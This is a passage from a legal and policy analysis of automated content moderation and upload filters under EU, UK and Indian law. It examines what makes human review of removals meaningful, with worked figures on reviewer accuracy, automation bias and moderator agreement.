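Much of the reasoning in the Polish case has little to do with copyright. In paragraph 67, the court says that any law that interferes with fundamental rights must contain clear rules and minimum safeguards, and that the need for them is "all the greater where the interference stems from an automated process". Article 5(8) of the EU's terrorist content Regulation also rules out a general monitoring obligation. The permission in *Glawischnig-Piesczek* could apply to terrorist content too. Supporters of filters had long argued that courts may order targeted monitoring for specifically identified content, and Stanford CIS (2019), a research centre on internet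 law, observed that the judgment supports their view.

Two differences from copyright could justify more filtering of terrorist content. First, the Court stressed in both copyright cases that intellectual property is not an absolute right, and a court might well tolerate more mistaken blocks to prevent an attack than to protect copyright. Second, Article 17(7) prescribes a result, whereas Article 5(3) of the terrorist content Regulation requires effective safeguards against wrong removals, which leaves more room for error.

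In *Glawischnig-Piesczek*, a court had already declared the comment illegal. An item may be on a shared list of terrorist hashes only because a company, or even a classifier, judged it to be terrorist content, which weighs against letting a filter remove matches alone. An authority's removal order is closer to the Austrian injunction, but it concerns one person's post.

The larger problem is that a defamatory comment mostly remains illegal when someone else repeats it. Paragraph 40 treats content as illegal because of the message it conveys. The legal definition of terrorist content includes the poster's purpose, so an identical file can carry a different message. Even for defamation, the Court's assumption may not always hold. A newspaper that reported on the Austrian case, printed the politician's photograph and quoted the comment would have published the combination that the Vienna court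 prohibited.

The requirement that filters distinguish adequately between lawful and unlawful content should therefore apply to terrorist content. The permission to block identical copies applies only in part, because a match doesn't show why someone posted the file.

A very large platform that an authority has found exposed to terrorist content cannot convincingly argue that its filter is its own choice, and therefore free from limits on state action, even though Article 5(8) also prevents authorities from requiring automated tools. The Copyright Directive doesn't mention filters either, but the CJEU looked at whether platforms had a practicable alternative. The argument is stronger for a provider without that status that filters under its own terms. Even then, Vargas Penagos points out in *The digital prior restraint* that states have a duty to protect expression from private interference,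 and that the Digital Services Act requires platforms to restrict content proportionately and with due regard to users' rights.

### Human review in the Copyright Directive and in German law

Article 17(9) of the Copyright Directive requires a person to review a block or removal only after the uploader objects. Its wording, that decisions to block or remove uploads "shall be subject to human review", could cover every block if read alone. But it comes at the end of a sentence about complaints, recital 70 requires human review of "any complaint", and the court interpreted the provision the same way in paragraph 94 of the Polish judgment. The directive separately requires rightholders to justify their requests for removal.

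Germany's Copyright Service Provider Act of 2021 (Urheberrechts-Diensteanbieter-Gesetz) requires platforms to presume that certain uses are lawful, which is meant to protect lawful uploads before anyone complains. To qualify, an upload must contain less than half of somebody else's work and combine it with other content. The use must also be either minor or flagged by the uploader as legally permitted. A use is minor if it earns no more than insignificant revenue and involves no more than 15 seconds of film or sound, 160 characters of text or 125 kilobytes of an image. The half-work limit does not apply to images, which a user may show in full.

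Suppose a film critic posts reviews with clips from a new release, and the studio has asked the platform to block the film.

| Upload | What the platform does first | When a person examines it |
|---|---|---|
| The whole film, with nothing added | Blocks it automatically | If the uploader complains |
| A non-commercial review with a 12-second clip | Publishes it and notifies the studio | If the studio complains |
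| A review with a 40-second clip, which the critic flags as a quotation | Publishes it and notifies the studio | If the studio complains |
| The same 40-second clip, when a trusted rightholder objects | Blocks it at once | Before the block, on the rightholder's side, and again when the platform decides the complaint |

The platform must tell the critic about the studio's request and let her flag her use of the 40-second clip before it blocks anything. Her review then stays online until the platform has decided any complaint, normally within a week. Impartial people must make that decision, and the platform is not liable for the upload until they do. If the critic repeatedly flags uploads wrongly, the platform must temporarily withdraw that option from her.

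A trusted rightholder can have an upload blocked immediately, before the platform makes its impartial decision. A natural person must first have examined the upload, and the rightholder must declare that the presumption is wrong and that leaving the upload online would significantly harm the work's commercial exploitation. A human therefore reviews the upload before it is blocked, but that person may well work for the rightholder.

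The thresholds solve the problem of assessment neatly because a machine can measure a clip's length without interpreting its content. The fifteen-second limit determines only whether an upload stays online during a dispute, not whether it is lawful, since a ten-second clip can infringe copyright and a ten-minute one can be a legitimate part of a long analysis. For longer clips, the uploader uses the flag to provide the context that the filter lacks.

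The platform may also block a lawful quotation if the critic overlooks the message, even though Article 17(7) protects lawful uploads whether or not anybody has flagged them. The CJEU did not resolve this in the Polish case, because it expressly left national implementing laws for later examination (paragraph 71).

Parts of the model would work badly for terrorist content. A fifteen-second clip of an execution can be propaganda, and a recruiter can tick a box as easily as a journalist can. Leaving terrorist content online for a week could also do much more harm than leaving up an unlicensed film clip for the same time. The procedure for trusted rightholders is a more useful precedent, because it allows an urgent block only if a person has looked at the content.

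### Prior restraint and the European Court of Human Rights

A filter that blocks a post before publication is a form of prior restraint, the old term for measures such as press licensing and injunctions against newspapers. Vargas Penagos classifies a tool as an upload filter by when it acts, not by its technology. A hash list is an upload filter if it checks videos before publication, but not if it checks videos already online.

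Prior restraints have some drawbacks that later removals don't always share. The speaker has to take the initiative to get permission or lift the ban, publication is delayed even when the speaker wins, and the decision-maker has to predict the effects of speech that nobody has yet read. Upload filters usually leave the initiative to the speaker, because the software blocks the file and nothing further happens unless the speaker complains.

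The European Court of Human Rights does not prohibit prior restraints. Vargas Penagos traces its approach from *Observer and Guardian v the United Kingdom* (1991), which called for "the most careful scrutiny" of such restraints, particularly on the press, because news loses value quickly. In *Ahmet Yıldırım v Turkey* (2012), the Court found that the authorities had violated freedom of expression by blocking all of Google Sites because of one allegedly unlawful page. The CJEU later cited the case when it required "a particularly tight legal framework" for filtering.

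In *Cumhuriyet Vakfı and Others v Turkey* (2013), which concerned an injunction against a newspaper, the Court was more specific about what scrutiny involves. It called for a close examination of the system's procedural safeguards, to prevent arbitrary restrictions. For a filter, the comparable questions would be who put the item on the list, what reason the user receives, how long the block lasts and who can lift it, and a provider cannot answer any of these by citing only its filter's precision.

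The European Court of Human Rights has also encouraged filtering. In *Sanchez v France* (2023), which concerned other people's comments on a politician's Facebook page, it considered some later moderation or automatic filtering desirable to identify "clearly unlawful comments" quickly, even without a notice from the injured person. This is compatible with the EU Court of Justice's judgments if "clearly" means that the comment needs no further assessment. But a filter built to catch clearly unlawful comments will also catch others.

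### Rulings of 2025 and 2026

Two recent CJEU judgments weaken the protection that platforms get from the ban on general monitoring. The judgment of 16 June 2026 in *WebGroup Czech Republic* and *Coyote System* dealt partly with a French prohibition on rebroadcasting drivers' alerts about certain roadside checks. Coyote System, which broadcasts such alerts, argued that the prohibition forced it to monitor its users. According to the law firm Matheson's *CJEU clarifies the limits of the hosting safe harbour for online platforms*, the Court held that only a neutral host can rely on the ban. A provider is no longer neutral if its algorithm determines, in the provider's own interest, how content is shown and with what priority, even if the provider doesn't know what the content is. A provider can still make basic recommendations from a user's preferences and remain neutral.

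In *AGCOM v Google Ireland*, the Court applied this approach to YouTube. A video platform that examines a creator's channel as part of an agreement to share advertising revenue knows the channel's essential content, so it cannot claim to be a neutral host for it.

States may therefore be able to require more monitoring by some large platforms than *Glawischnig-Piesczek* suggested. This doesn't make an indiscriminate filter lawful, because users' freedom of expression doesn't depend on whether the platform is neutral. Users do lose some protection, though, because the Polish judgment treated the ban on general monitoring as an additional safeguard for them. The *Coyote System* ruling also confirmed that automatically blocking identified illegal information, or its equivalent, is not general monitoring. That rule suits traffic alerts, because software can compare an alert's place and time with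 those of a prohibition.

*Russmedia*, a Grand Chamber judgment of 2 December 2025, is harder to reconcile with the earlier cases. An anonymous user of an online marketplace had posted an advertisement that falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services. According to Korpisaari (2026), in *The CJEU's Russmedia Judgment*, the Court held that the operator may be jointly responsible for the personal data in such posts, and that the liability exemptions for hosts cannot limit its duties under data protection law. Before publication, the operator must detect whether a listing contains sensitive data and verify that the data are the advertiser's own or that another ground, such as explicit consent, applies. Otherwise it must refuse the listing, according to Mondaq's *Toward a Two Tier Liability Regime for Online Platforms*.

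Identity and consent are facts outside the advertisement, so a filter that sees only the text and pictures cannot establish them. In the copyright cases, the need for such facts counted against automatic blocking, but *Russmedia* requires the operator to obtain them in advance and keep the post offline if it can't. That requirement makes sense for an advertisement that could expose someone to serious harm, and checking an advertiser's identity is simpler than judging a parody. But sensitive data also include political opinions and religious beliefs, which appear in much reporting on extremism. If courts extend these duties from marketplaces to social networks, a provider could have to withhold a report about a named preacher's beliefs until it had found a legal ground for the data in it. Keller expects the judgment to give platforms an incentive to remove far more lawful expression (*In Russmedia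 Ruling, the GDPR Displaces Europe's Rules for Online Speech*, 2026).

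## Oversight, review and verification as legal requirements

A court can rule that a filter must not decide alone but leave open what a person must do. Legislators have called the person's role "human oversight", "human review", "human intervention" and "verification", and they rarely define these terms. The terms cover at least five different tasks, and a provider can do one well while neglecting the others.

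### Five jobs for a person

When the provider's system removed the journalist's video on the strength of its score alone, a person could have stepped in at several points.

| Job | What the person does | What it would mean for the journalist |
|---|---|---|
| Prior verification | Checks each result before it takes effect | Someone watches her video before it comes down |
| Later verification | Checks results already in effect, usually a sample | Someone may find the mistake next day, if the sample includes her video |
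| Review on complaint | Looks at a result again because the user objected | Someone watches the video once she complains |
| Supervision | Follows the system's errors and adjusts it | An analyst notices that news accounts win many complaints and raises the threshold for them |
| Control over use | Decides whether, where and for what the system runs | A manager exempts news accounts from automatic removal |

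Supervising a filter and controlling its use can prevent far more mistakes than checking single posts. A moderator who restores the journalist's video doesn't change the filter, which may well remove her next one. But even good supervision doesn't ensure that a person reviews her case.

Policy documents more often describe human oversight in terms of a loop. The High-Level Expert Group on AI, which advised the European Commission, described three arrangements in its 2019 ethics guidelines. A human "in the loop" can intervene in every decision the system makes. A human "on the loop" takes part in the design and monitors the system while it runs. A human "in command" oversees the system's overall activity, including its legal and social effects, and decides whether, when and how to use it.

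These labels roughly match prior verification, supervision and control over use, but they don't clearly cover later verification or review on complaint, the forms that moderation law relies on most. The definition of "in the loop" also depends on whether a human can intervene, so it arguably includes a moderator who could stop any removal but never reviews one. When a platform says it keeps humans in the loop, users still don't know whether anyone sees a post before it is removed, afterwards, or only if they complain.

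### When the GDPR treats a removal as automated

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the closest EU law comes to a general right to a human decision. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The word "solely" seems to let a provider avoid the rule easily by having someone approve automated decisions without reviewing them.

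The CJEU made that harder in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. SCHUFA had calculated a score for a person, and a lender then refused that person a loan. SCHUFA argued that it had only prepared the decision and that the lender had made it. The Court held that calculating the score can itself be the decision, if the lender "draws strongly" on the score (paragraph 48) and the score plays a determining role (paragraph 50). Otherwise nobody could properly account for the refusal, because the agency would not have made the decision and the lender could not explain the score. The Court also treated Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the person affected never invokes it (paragraph 52).

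Suppose a moderator has to confirm every removal that a classifier proposes, and she confirms 998 out of 1,000 after a few seconds each. Under the reasoning in *SCHUFA*, the classifier's score probably plays the determining role, so the removals are automated decisions even though a person approved each one. If she studied each post and overturned 200 of the proposals, the score would have prompted her review but not determined the outcome. The Court set no numerical threshold, and a high rate of agreement isn't conclusive, because the classifier may be right nearly every time.

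A post linked to an account is personal data, but it is less clear that removing the post affects its author enough for Article 22 to apply. Asking whether the effect is significant gives more sensible results than arguing that removal always has legal effects because it enforces a contract, the platform's terms and conditions. By that argument, deleting a single spam comment would have legal effects. Losing one joke usually isn't significant, but a journalist who loses her account may lose her archive, her audience and part of her income.

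The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, issued draft guidance in 2025. According to Mondaq's *The Digital Services Act and the GDPR quo vadis*, the draft accepted that removing content or suspending an account may be a solely automated decision. A provider that decides without human involvement would then need one of the exceptions in Article 22(2) of the GDPR, which cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, based on the person's explicit consent, or authorised by EU or national law with suitable safeguards.

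Some respondents to the consultation objected to any use of Article 22 against the automated removal of illegal content. In its account of the consultation, the EDPB (2026) answered that the Digital Services Act (DSA) supplies the suitable safeguards, and it recognised moderation as a substantial public interest. This recognition matters because Article 22(4) restricts automated decisions based on sensitive data, which a filter for extremist content can hardly avoid using.

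If the Board is right, Article 22 doesn't give the journalist a human check before a platform removes her video. She gets a statement of reasons and a complaint procedure, which qualified staff must supervise under Article 20(6) of the DSA. Enarsson (2025), in *Transparent, Rapid and Contextualised*, found the same pattern across the EU's moderation rules, which seldom state a need for human input on context and leave it to users to ask for human review. Some also set deadlines that practically require automation. Under the EU's hate speech code, for example, platforms committed to review most reports within 24 hours.

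The Board's answer leaves two gaps. Its point was about notices, and it cited Article 16(6) of the DSA, which governs how providers handle them. But platforms start most removals themselves. When they search for content on their own initiative, Article 7 only ensures that they don't lose their exemption from liability by doing so. Other articles regulate automated removal in general, by requiring providers to disclose it and platforms to hear complaints about it. Those requirements can be read as authorising automated removal, but they are a weaker basis for it than a provision that permits it.

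The other gap concerns providers with fewer duties. A cloud storage service that isn't an online platform has to state its reasons for removing content but need not run a complaint procedure, and neither do small platforms. Their users therefore have fewer of the safeguards on which the exception depends, and a stronger argument that a person should have reviewed the content before it was removed.

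Article 22 may cover more than removals. The final version of the EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) does not rule out that showing someone particular content through a recommender system is a "decision", notably where the consequences can be serious. If it is, it would be odd to exclude a drastic cut in the visibility of somebody's posts, which can harm a professional video maker as much as a removal.

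A fine against the taxi company Uber shows how Article 22 works where no law like the DSA supplies an exception. The EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* reports that the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 under Articles 22 and 13. Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's systems could automatically suspend drivers for suspected fraud or low ratings, and persistently low ratings could lead to permanent deactivation. The authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said the decisions "should first have been reviewed by a human", according to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026). Uber said it would appeal.

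Verdier demands prior verification, which the Board's position on moderation does not require. A video maker who loses an account can be as badly off as a driver who loses access to the app. Only the video company can rely on the DSA, but that difference has little to do with how much a person would improve either decision.

### What the AI Act offers

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act of 2024 contains the most detailed rules on human oversight in EU law, but it doesn't cover moderation. It applies to "high-risk" systems, most of which are defined by a list of uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and law enforcement. During the negotiations, the European Parliament tried to add the recommender systems of large social networks, but the final text left them out. For AI models built into the largest platforms, recital 118 refers to the risk management rules of the DSA. Article 7 lets the Commission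 add uses to the list, but only within the areas already on it, and moderation doesn't fit comfortably into any of these.

The criteria are still useful to a provider or an authority that needs a more specific standard than "effective safeguards". Under Article 14(4), a system must be designed so that the people overseeing it can understand its abilities and limits, notice faults, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse a result, and stop the system. Article 26(2) requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

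A reviewer has little to help them interpret the system's output correctly if the moderation queue shows the journalist's video with the words "terrorism, 0.96". It would be better if the queue also marked the thirty seconds that raised the score and included a warning that the classifier can't tell propaganda from a report that quotes it. Reviewers also need to be able to stop the system. If a rule starts removing every obituary in Arabic, someone on the night shift should be able to switch it off without waiting for the engineers to arrive in the morning.

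Article 14(5) goes further for systems that identify people remotely by their biometric features. With some exceptions, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. Article 5(3) of the terrorist content Regulation mentions "human oversight and verification" without specifying how many people must check or when. Legislators can evidently write an explicit requirement for prior verification when they want one, so this contrast is a further reason not to read a duty to check every removal into Article 5(3).

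### A share of detections in the UK, a periodic review in India

Ofcom has come closer than any EU text to asking for a set amount of human checking. Its measure on intimate images shared without consent recommends hash matching and has applied since 30 September 2026, according to Ofcom's *Enforcement programme into measures being taken by services*. It covers services including large ones at medium or high risk of such abuse, and pornographic and file-sharing sites of any size at high risk.

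Under Ofcom's *Draft amendments to Illegal content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services* (2026), providers should ensure that "human moderators review and assess an appropriate proportion of detected content". The proportion depends on how far the provider's own monitoring justifies confidence in the matches. For content that goes to review, it also depends on how severely the images could harm the people depicted or those who see them, and on how a wrong decision would affect the user who posted them.

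The measure also distinguishes between verified and unverified hashes. A hash is "verified" if someone had determined that the image was intimate image abuse by the time the hash was added to the database. A hash may be unverified because, for instance, the person depicted created it on her own phone so that no stranger had to see the image. The first time an upload matches an unverified hash, the provider should treat the match only as grounds for suspicion and review the upload. After that, or if the hash was verified from the start, the provider may take matching uploads down at once if it has enough confidence in the technology. One early check can therefore support thousands of removals. However, the clause on first matches doesn't specify that a person must do the review, because it refers to the provider's ordinary moderation process.

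A provider should also configure the matching to strike "an appropriate balance between precision and recall", considering what share of detections are false positives and how well its systems identify those errors. It should review this balance at least every six months and record in writing how it was reached. That record could be more useful to an outside supervisor than an assurance that humans are involved, because it shows which errors the provider knew about and what it did about them.

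The measure does not specify what proportion of matches humans should review. A random sample of 400 would give the provider a decent estimate of precision, which would serve supervision well. If there were 100,000 matches, however, only one affected user in 250 would get a human check. In *Ofcom's proactive technology measures*, Graham Smith (2025), a lawyer who writes about internet law, made a related complaint that Ofcom's wider proposals of June 2025 described a process for evaluating and configuring technology without setting any concrete parameters. Because the duties affect freedom of expression, they must meet human rights requirements of clarity and certainty, and a provider can follow such a process conscientiously and still remove a great deal of lawful speech.

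Ofcom's codes are not strictly binding. According to a UK government memorandum, a provider may choose other measures if it can show that they are equally effective, but one that follows all the relevant measures counts as having complied. Most providers will presumably prefer that certainty. The UK government's *Explanatory memorandum draft amendments to the illegal content codes of practice* presents hash matching as a way to detect identical images without human review of every upload. British policy thus deliberately accepts some removals without human review, provided that people check enough of the others.

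Ofcom's *Statement* (2026), published on 16 November, recommends hash matching to detect terrorist content. It also recommends technology that can detect previously unidentified images of child sexual abuse, and DCMS's *Updates to the Illegal Content and Protection of Children Codes of Practice* (2026) lists a separate code for this "unknown content". Parliament has 40 days to object, and the measures take effect 21 days after Ofcom issues them, according to the responsible minister, Murray (2026), in *Updates to Ofcom's Online Safety Codes of Practice*. They therefore can't apply before 2027. Ofcom plans to consult in spring 2027 on using proactive technology against a wider range of harms.

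Rule 4(4) of India's Intermediary Guidelines of 2021 requires large social media services to have "appropriate human oversight" of the automated tools they use to find depictions of rape and child sexual abuse, and exact copies of material they have already had to remove. This oversight must include a periodic review of the tools' accuracy and fairness, their tendency towards bias and discrimination, and their effect on privacy and security.

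This list is better than most, because a provider that examined only average accuracy would clearly have left out part of the review. But the rule sets no review interval, acceptable error rate or duty to publish the results, and it doesn't require anyone to look at a particular post. Rule 4(8) separately requires a large service that removes content on its own initiative for breaking the rules on prohibited material to notify the user beforehand, with reasons, and give her a reasonable opportunity to dispute the removal. A grievance officer oversees how the service handles these disputes.

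The table sets these rules beside the EU texts. Very few of them require a person to check a result before it takes effect.

| Rule | What people have to do | When | Does it apply to moderation in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Play a real part in decisions with significant effects | Before the decision, unless an exception applies | Yes, but the DSA probably supplies an exception |
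| DSA, Article 20(6) | Supervise decisions on complaints | After a complaint | Yes, for online platforms except small ones |
| Copyright Directive, Article 17(9) | Review a block or removal | After a complaint | Yes, for large sharing platforms |
| Terrorist content Regulation, Article 5(3) | Oversee and verify | Not stated | Yes, for providers designated as exposed |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Oversee the system and be able to stop it | While it is in use, and before any action on a biometric match | No |
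| Ofcom's measure on intimate images | Review an appropriate proportion of matches | Not stated; the precision and recall balance every six months | Yes, as a recommended way to comply |
| India, rule 4(4) | Oversee and review the tools | "Periodic" | Yes, for large social media services |

### When a check counts

A provider can evade every rule in the table in the same way, by putting a person where the rule requires one but arranging the work so that the person changes nothing. A reviewer in that position is rubber-stamping, which means she would have approved the result whether or not it was right. This definition makes it possible to test for rubber-stamping.

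Under this definition, a reviewer who approves 99% of removals may be doing her job perfectly, if 99% of them are correct. The provider can test this by adding posts with known answers to her queue. If she approves removing planted news reports as readily as genuine propaganda, her approval is not evidence that a removal is correct. The definition also applies to people who mean well, such as a conscientious moderator whose screen never includes the journalist's voiceover.

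By definition, the result of a useful check depends on the reviewer's judgement. The reviewer must therefore at least be able to form a judgement, have the power to change the result, and be willing to use that power.

A reviewer needs competence, information and time to form a judgement. Competence includes knowing the language of the post, the rule and its exceptions, and something about the conflict or country concerned. The reviewer also needs the facts that determine whether the post falls into a prohibited category, which for terrorist content include evidence of the poster's purpose. Early guidance on Article 22 of the GDPR required a reviewer to consider all the relevant data and to have the authority and competence to change the decision. It didn't mention time, perhaps because its drafters were thinking of loan and job applications rather than queues of videos awaiting review.

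The cost of human review depends on how long each decision takes. TikTok made about 98 million automated removals in the EU in the first half of 2026. If reviewers spent thirty seconds on each removal and worked 800 hours each in the half-year, TikTok would need about 1,000 more of them. At five minutes per removal, enough to watch a short video, read the replies and look through the account, it would need about 10,000. A company of TikTok's size could afford 1,000 more reviewers, which makes the shorter review tempting, but many videos are longer than thirty seconds.

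Authority means that the moderator's decision takes effect. If she can only recommend that a video stay up, and the system removes it anyway unless a supervisor answers within the hour, the outcome depends on the supervisor's availability. The *SCHUFA* ruling supports this condition most directly, because a score still plays the determining role when the person who receives it can't depart from it.

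None of these laws includes the last condition, that overturning a result must not disadvantage the reviewer, but without it the other conditions can be ineffective. A contractor might pay moderators a bonus for handling 400 items a day, when approving a removal takes one click and overturning it requires a written explanation. Or a moderator who restores a propaganda video by mistake might face dismissal, while one who confirms the removal of a news report faces no consequences. In either case, a sensible employee will confirm doubtful removals, whatever her training. A bonus for each overturned removal would be just as bad, because it would put propaganda back online.

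These conditions are a minimum and don't guarantee a good decision, but an authority can use them to reject a check without first proving that its results are bad. The authority can ask which languages the reviewers know, what their screens show, what the median time per item is, who can reverse a removal and how the employer calculates pay.

### What the person is there to do

Even a check that meets all five conditions may be the wrong kind. The American legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price argued in 2022 that lawmakers put people into automated systems for different purposes. A person may correct errors and bias, take over when the system fails, give reasons that make a decision legitimate, protect the dignity of those affected, or be someone to hold accountable. Others slow the system down, help users deal with it, serve as proof that somebody has respected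 human values, or keep a job that would otherwise disappear.

The table takes five of these purposes and applies them to content removal.

| Purpose | Suitable form of involvement | What would miss the purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Correct errors | Checks by people who know more about the post than the software did, with results that go back into the system | A second look at the same clip with the same missing facts |
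| Give reasons | A person who takes the decision, or reconsiders it, and can state the facts behind it | A signature on a notice that a model wrote afterwards |
| Accountability | A named manager with power over thresholds, staffing and use | Blame for the moderator who had thirty seconds |
| Dignity | Someone who hears the user and answers her | Sampling that she never learns about |
| Slow the system | Approval before a rule or hash takes effect widely | Review on complaint, after the removals |

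Rachel Griffin and Erik Stallman considered in 2024 which purposes of human involvement fit the DSA. They favour improving the systems and ensuring that decisions have proper reasons that users can understand. They doubt that dignity is a good ground for human involvement, because many moderators work in poor conditions, and they apply the same objection to keeping people employed for its own sake. They also do not think the Act needs a human for accountability, because it already has liability rules and regulators to enforce them.

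Their argument about dignity is strong against a duty to check everything, because thousands of people would have to watch executions all day so that every uploader, including recruiters, could get a human decision. It is weaker against a duty to hear users who object, because far fewer posts reach that stage and many of them are harmless. A person whom a company has wrongly associated with terrorism also has a real interest in being heard by someone who can understand the accusation.

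They are right that a company shouldn't be able to shift responsibility to a moderator. A fine falls on the provider whether or not anyone watched the video. But a regulator still has to establish why a filter removed so many news reports, and that is easier if a particular manager approved its threshold and recorded the reasons. The manager need never look at a post, because accountability depends on control over how the filter is used, which a moderator doesn't have.

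The purposes can also conflict. Someone whose job is to slow the system down makes it harder to meet a one-hour deadline for a removal order, or to remove a live video of an attack before it spreads. Slowing the system makes more sense earlier, when staff add a hash to a list or put a new rule into operation, because an hour's delay then can prevent thousands of wrong removals. But correcting errors requires people to look at posts after the rule takes effect, because some mistakes will involve uses of a file that nobody had thought of when approving the hash.

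The stated purposes of Article 5(3) of the terrorist content Regulation are to ensure accuracy and avoid wrong removals. An exposed provider therefore has to use people mainly to correct errors. Making a manager responsible for the filter doesn't satisfy the clause if the manager never learns how often it is wrong. A large staff of reviewers isn't enough either if their corrections only restore individual posts and the filter keeps making the same mistake.

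## What human verification adds in practice

Reviewers can correct a filter's errors only if they can tell its wrong flags from its right ones. The hypothetical filter that scanned 10 million posts flagged 950 terrorist posts and 9,999 others, so its precision was about 9%. Suppose reviewers check every flagged post before the provider removes anything, and they confirm 90% of the true flags.

| Share of false flags that reviewers confirm | Terrorist posts removed | Other posts removed | Precision |
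|---|---|---|---|
| No review at all | 950 | 9,999 | 9% |
| 1% | 855 | 100 | 90% |
| 10% | 855 | 1,000 | 46% |
| 50% | 855 | 5,000 | 15% |
| 90% | 855 | 8,999 | 9% |

In the last row, the reviewers choose which posts to restore no better than chance, even though overturning a tenth of the removals they see may make them look conscientious.

The effect of human review on precision depends on the share of true flags that reviewers confirm divided by the share of false flags they confirm. Multiplying the filter's odds that a flagged post is terrorist content by this ratio gives the odds for a post removed after review. The filter's odds are 950 to 9,999, or about 0.095. If reviewers confirm 90% of the true flags and 10% of the false ones, the ratio is 9, which raises the odds to 0.86 and precision to 46%. If they defer to the filter when in doubt and confirm half of the false flags, the ratio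 falls to 1.8. If they confirm true and false flags at the same rate, the review takes time but doesn't change precision.

In every row, the reviewers leave up 95 terrorist posts that the filter had caught, which lowers recall from 95% to 85.5%.

### Review on the front line

Much of what is known about how people check suspected terrorist content comes from interviews. FRA interviewed 62 experts for its January 2026 study and doesn't claim that they are representative. According to FRA, specialist in-house teams assess what authorities flag, while frontline moderators assess what software flags. Software flags the overwhelming majority of suspected terrorist content, so frontline moderators, who have less specialised training, do most of the checking.

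Interviewees said these moderators have 10 to 20 seconds for each item. That may be enough for a simple case, but not for one that involves local context or an unfamiliar dialect. The journalist's video lasts two minutes, so a moderator would not have time to watch all of it. Training usually covers only the obvious signs of terrorist content, and some companies provide detailed guidance only in English, even for moderators who work in other languages.

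Moderators who are unsure can escalate a case to the in-house team, but contractors limit how often they can do this. One interviewee gave the example of a moderator who is allowed one escalation an hour, which is one case in 180 at 20 seconds an item. In other doubtful cases, the interviewee said, the moderator will click "Remove" and move on "because that's the safer thing". Under these conditions, even a careful, unbiased reviewer confirms many false flags.

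Review can also come too late. An interviewee with moderation experience said that during high-risk events, such as public protests, a provider removes everything its tools flag as potentially problematic and has people review it afterwards, which can take up to 24 hours. A post about where to meet that evening may be useless by the time a reviewer restores it. Another interviewee said that moderators could not keep up with the surge in content after the Hamas attacks of 7 October 2023 and might remove posts almost automatically.

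Experts from large providers were more favourable. They said that robust teams with different specialisations handle terrorist content, and that a moderator generally assesses an item before it is removed. The two accounts may describe different companies, or different teams at the same company. The interviews convincingly explain how reviewers come to approve wrong removals, but they can't establish how often this happens. One expert thought the software over-flags only slightly more than the moderators do.

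### How often moderators agree

Disagreement between reviewers sets a lower limit on their average error rate. If a post has a right answer and two reviewers classify it differently, at least one of them is wrong. Two reviewers who disagree on 20% of such posts must therefore be wrong at least 10% of the time on average.

*Venire* (2024), which presents a tool for sending difficult cases to a panel of moderators, found only two earlier studies that had directly measured how often Reddit moderators disagree. The rates were 23% and 13%, which implies average error rates of at least about 12% and 7%. The moderators' answers also differed from what had actually happened to the comments in 26% to 28% of cases. The 10% error rates in the example above are therefore not pessimistic.

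Raw agreement can overstate how consistently moderators judge posts, because some agreement happens by chance. Two moderators who each confirm 90% of flags at random will agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82). Researchers correct for this with kappa, which is observed agreement minus chance agreement, divided by one minus chance agreement. If two moderators each confirm 90% of flags and agree on 90% of posts, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

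In *Who Should Set the Standards?* (2025), annotators judged Arabic posts that Facebook had censored. Agreement between annotators, measured by kappa, was 0.52 when they applied Facebook's rules and 0.37 when they gave their personal opinions. Written rules evidently improved agreement, but annotators applying the same rules to the same post still often disagreed.

Low agreement with moderators' decisions can come from hard cases or missing context as well as from bad moderation. In Singh and colleagues' audit of Bluesky, annotators who checked a sample of the service's labels agreed with 90.3% of those in categories that software mostly handles and 75.5% of those in categories that staff mostly handle. This gap doesn't show that the software is more accurate, because the staff get the harder categories and the annotators saw each post in isolation, whereas Bluesky's moderators may have seen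 the thread. The annotators agreed with 91% of the labels on posts that started a thread and 72% of those on replies.

A provider can respond to individual error by requiring two people to confirm each removal. If each has the 90% and 10% rates from the example, and their mistakes are independent, the provider removes about 770 terrorist posts and 100 others. Precision rises to 88.5%, but recall falls to 77%. The second review adds much less if both people see the same clip without its caption, because they will tend to make the same mistakes.

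Reddit moderators have overruled bots on a large scale. *The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4.3 million moderation actions from 24 communities over the five years ending in November 2022. About 13.5% of the actions were part of disputes, in which different moderators, human or bot, made opposite decisions about the same item. In 87% of disputes, a bot acted first and a person made the final decision. This figure presumably covers only disputes involving a bot, because disputes among people alone account for more than half of the disputed actions. In 93% of the cases where a person had the final decision after a bot, the person restored what the bot had removed.

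Reddit is about as favourable a setting for human review as one could find, because its moderators are volunteers who know their community and can read the whole discussion, and some of the bots they overruled were simple word filters. Alipour and colleagues also treat the last decision as the correct one, so their data show that people change results but not whether the changes are improvements. When one human moderator reversed another, the one who made the reversal had on average 51 days more experience, which is mild evidence that at least some of the changes were corrections.

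### Deferring to the machine

People readily overrule a crude word filter but find it harder to overrule a system that looks competent. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) reviews decades of research on automation bias, including studies in which people followed a system's advice despite evidence that it was wrong. In one of its examples, London police officers checking matches from a live facial recognition system judged them correct at three times the true rate. Training reduces this bias but doesn't eliminate it.

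Sekwenz and colleagues measured the effect in an experiment on reporting illegal posts, a task close to moderation. Each of the 300 participants who had AI help handled one post on which the AI was right and one on which it was wrong. Those who saw a single suggested legal provision chose correctly 86.7% of the time when the AI was right and 46% when it was wrong. For those who saw arguments for and against several provisions, the figures were 82% and 74%. At these rates, the single suggestion leads to more correct choices overall only if the AI is right more than about 86% of the time.

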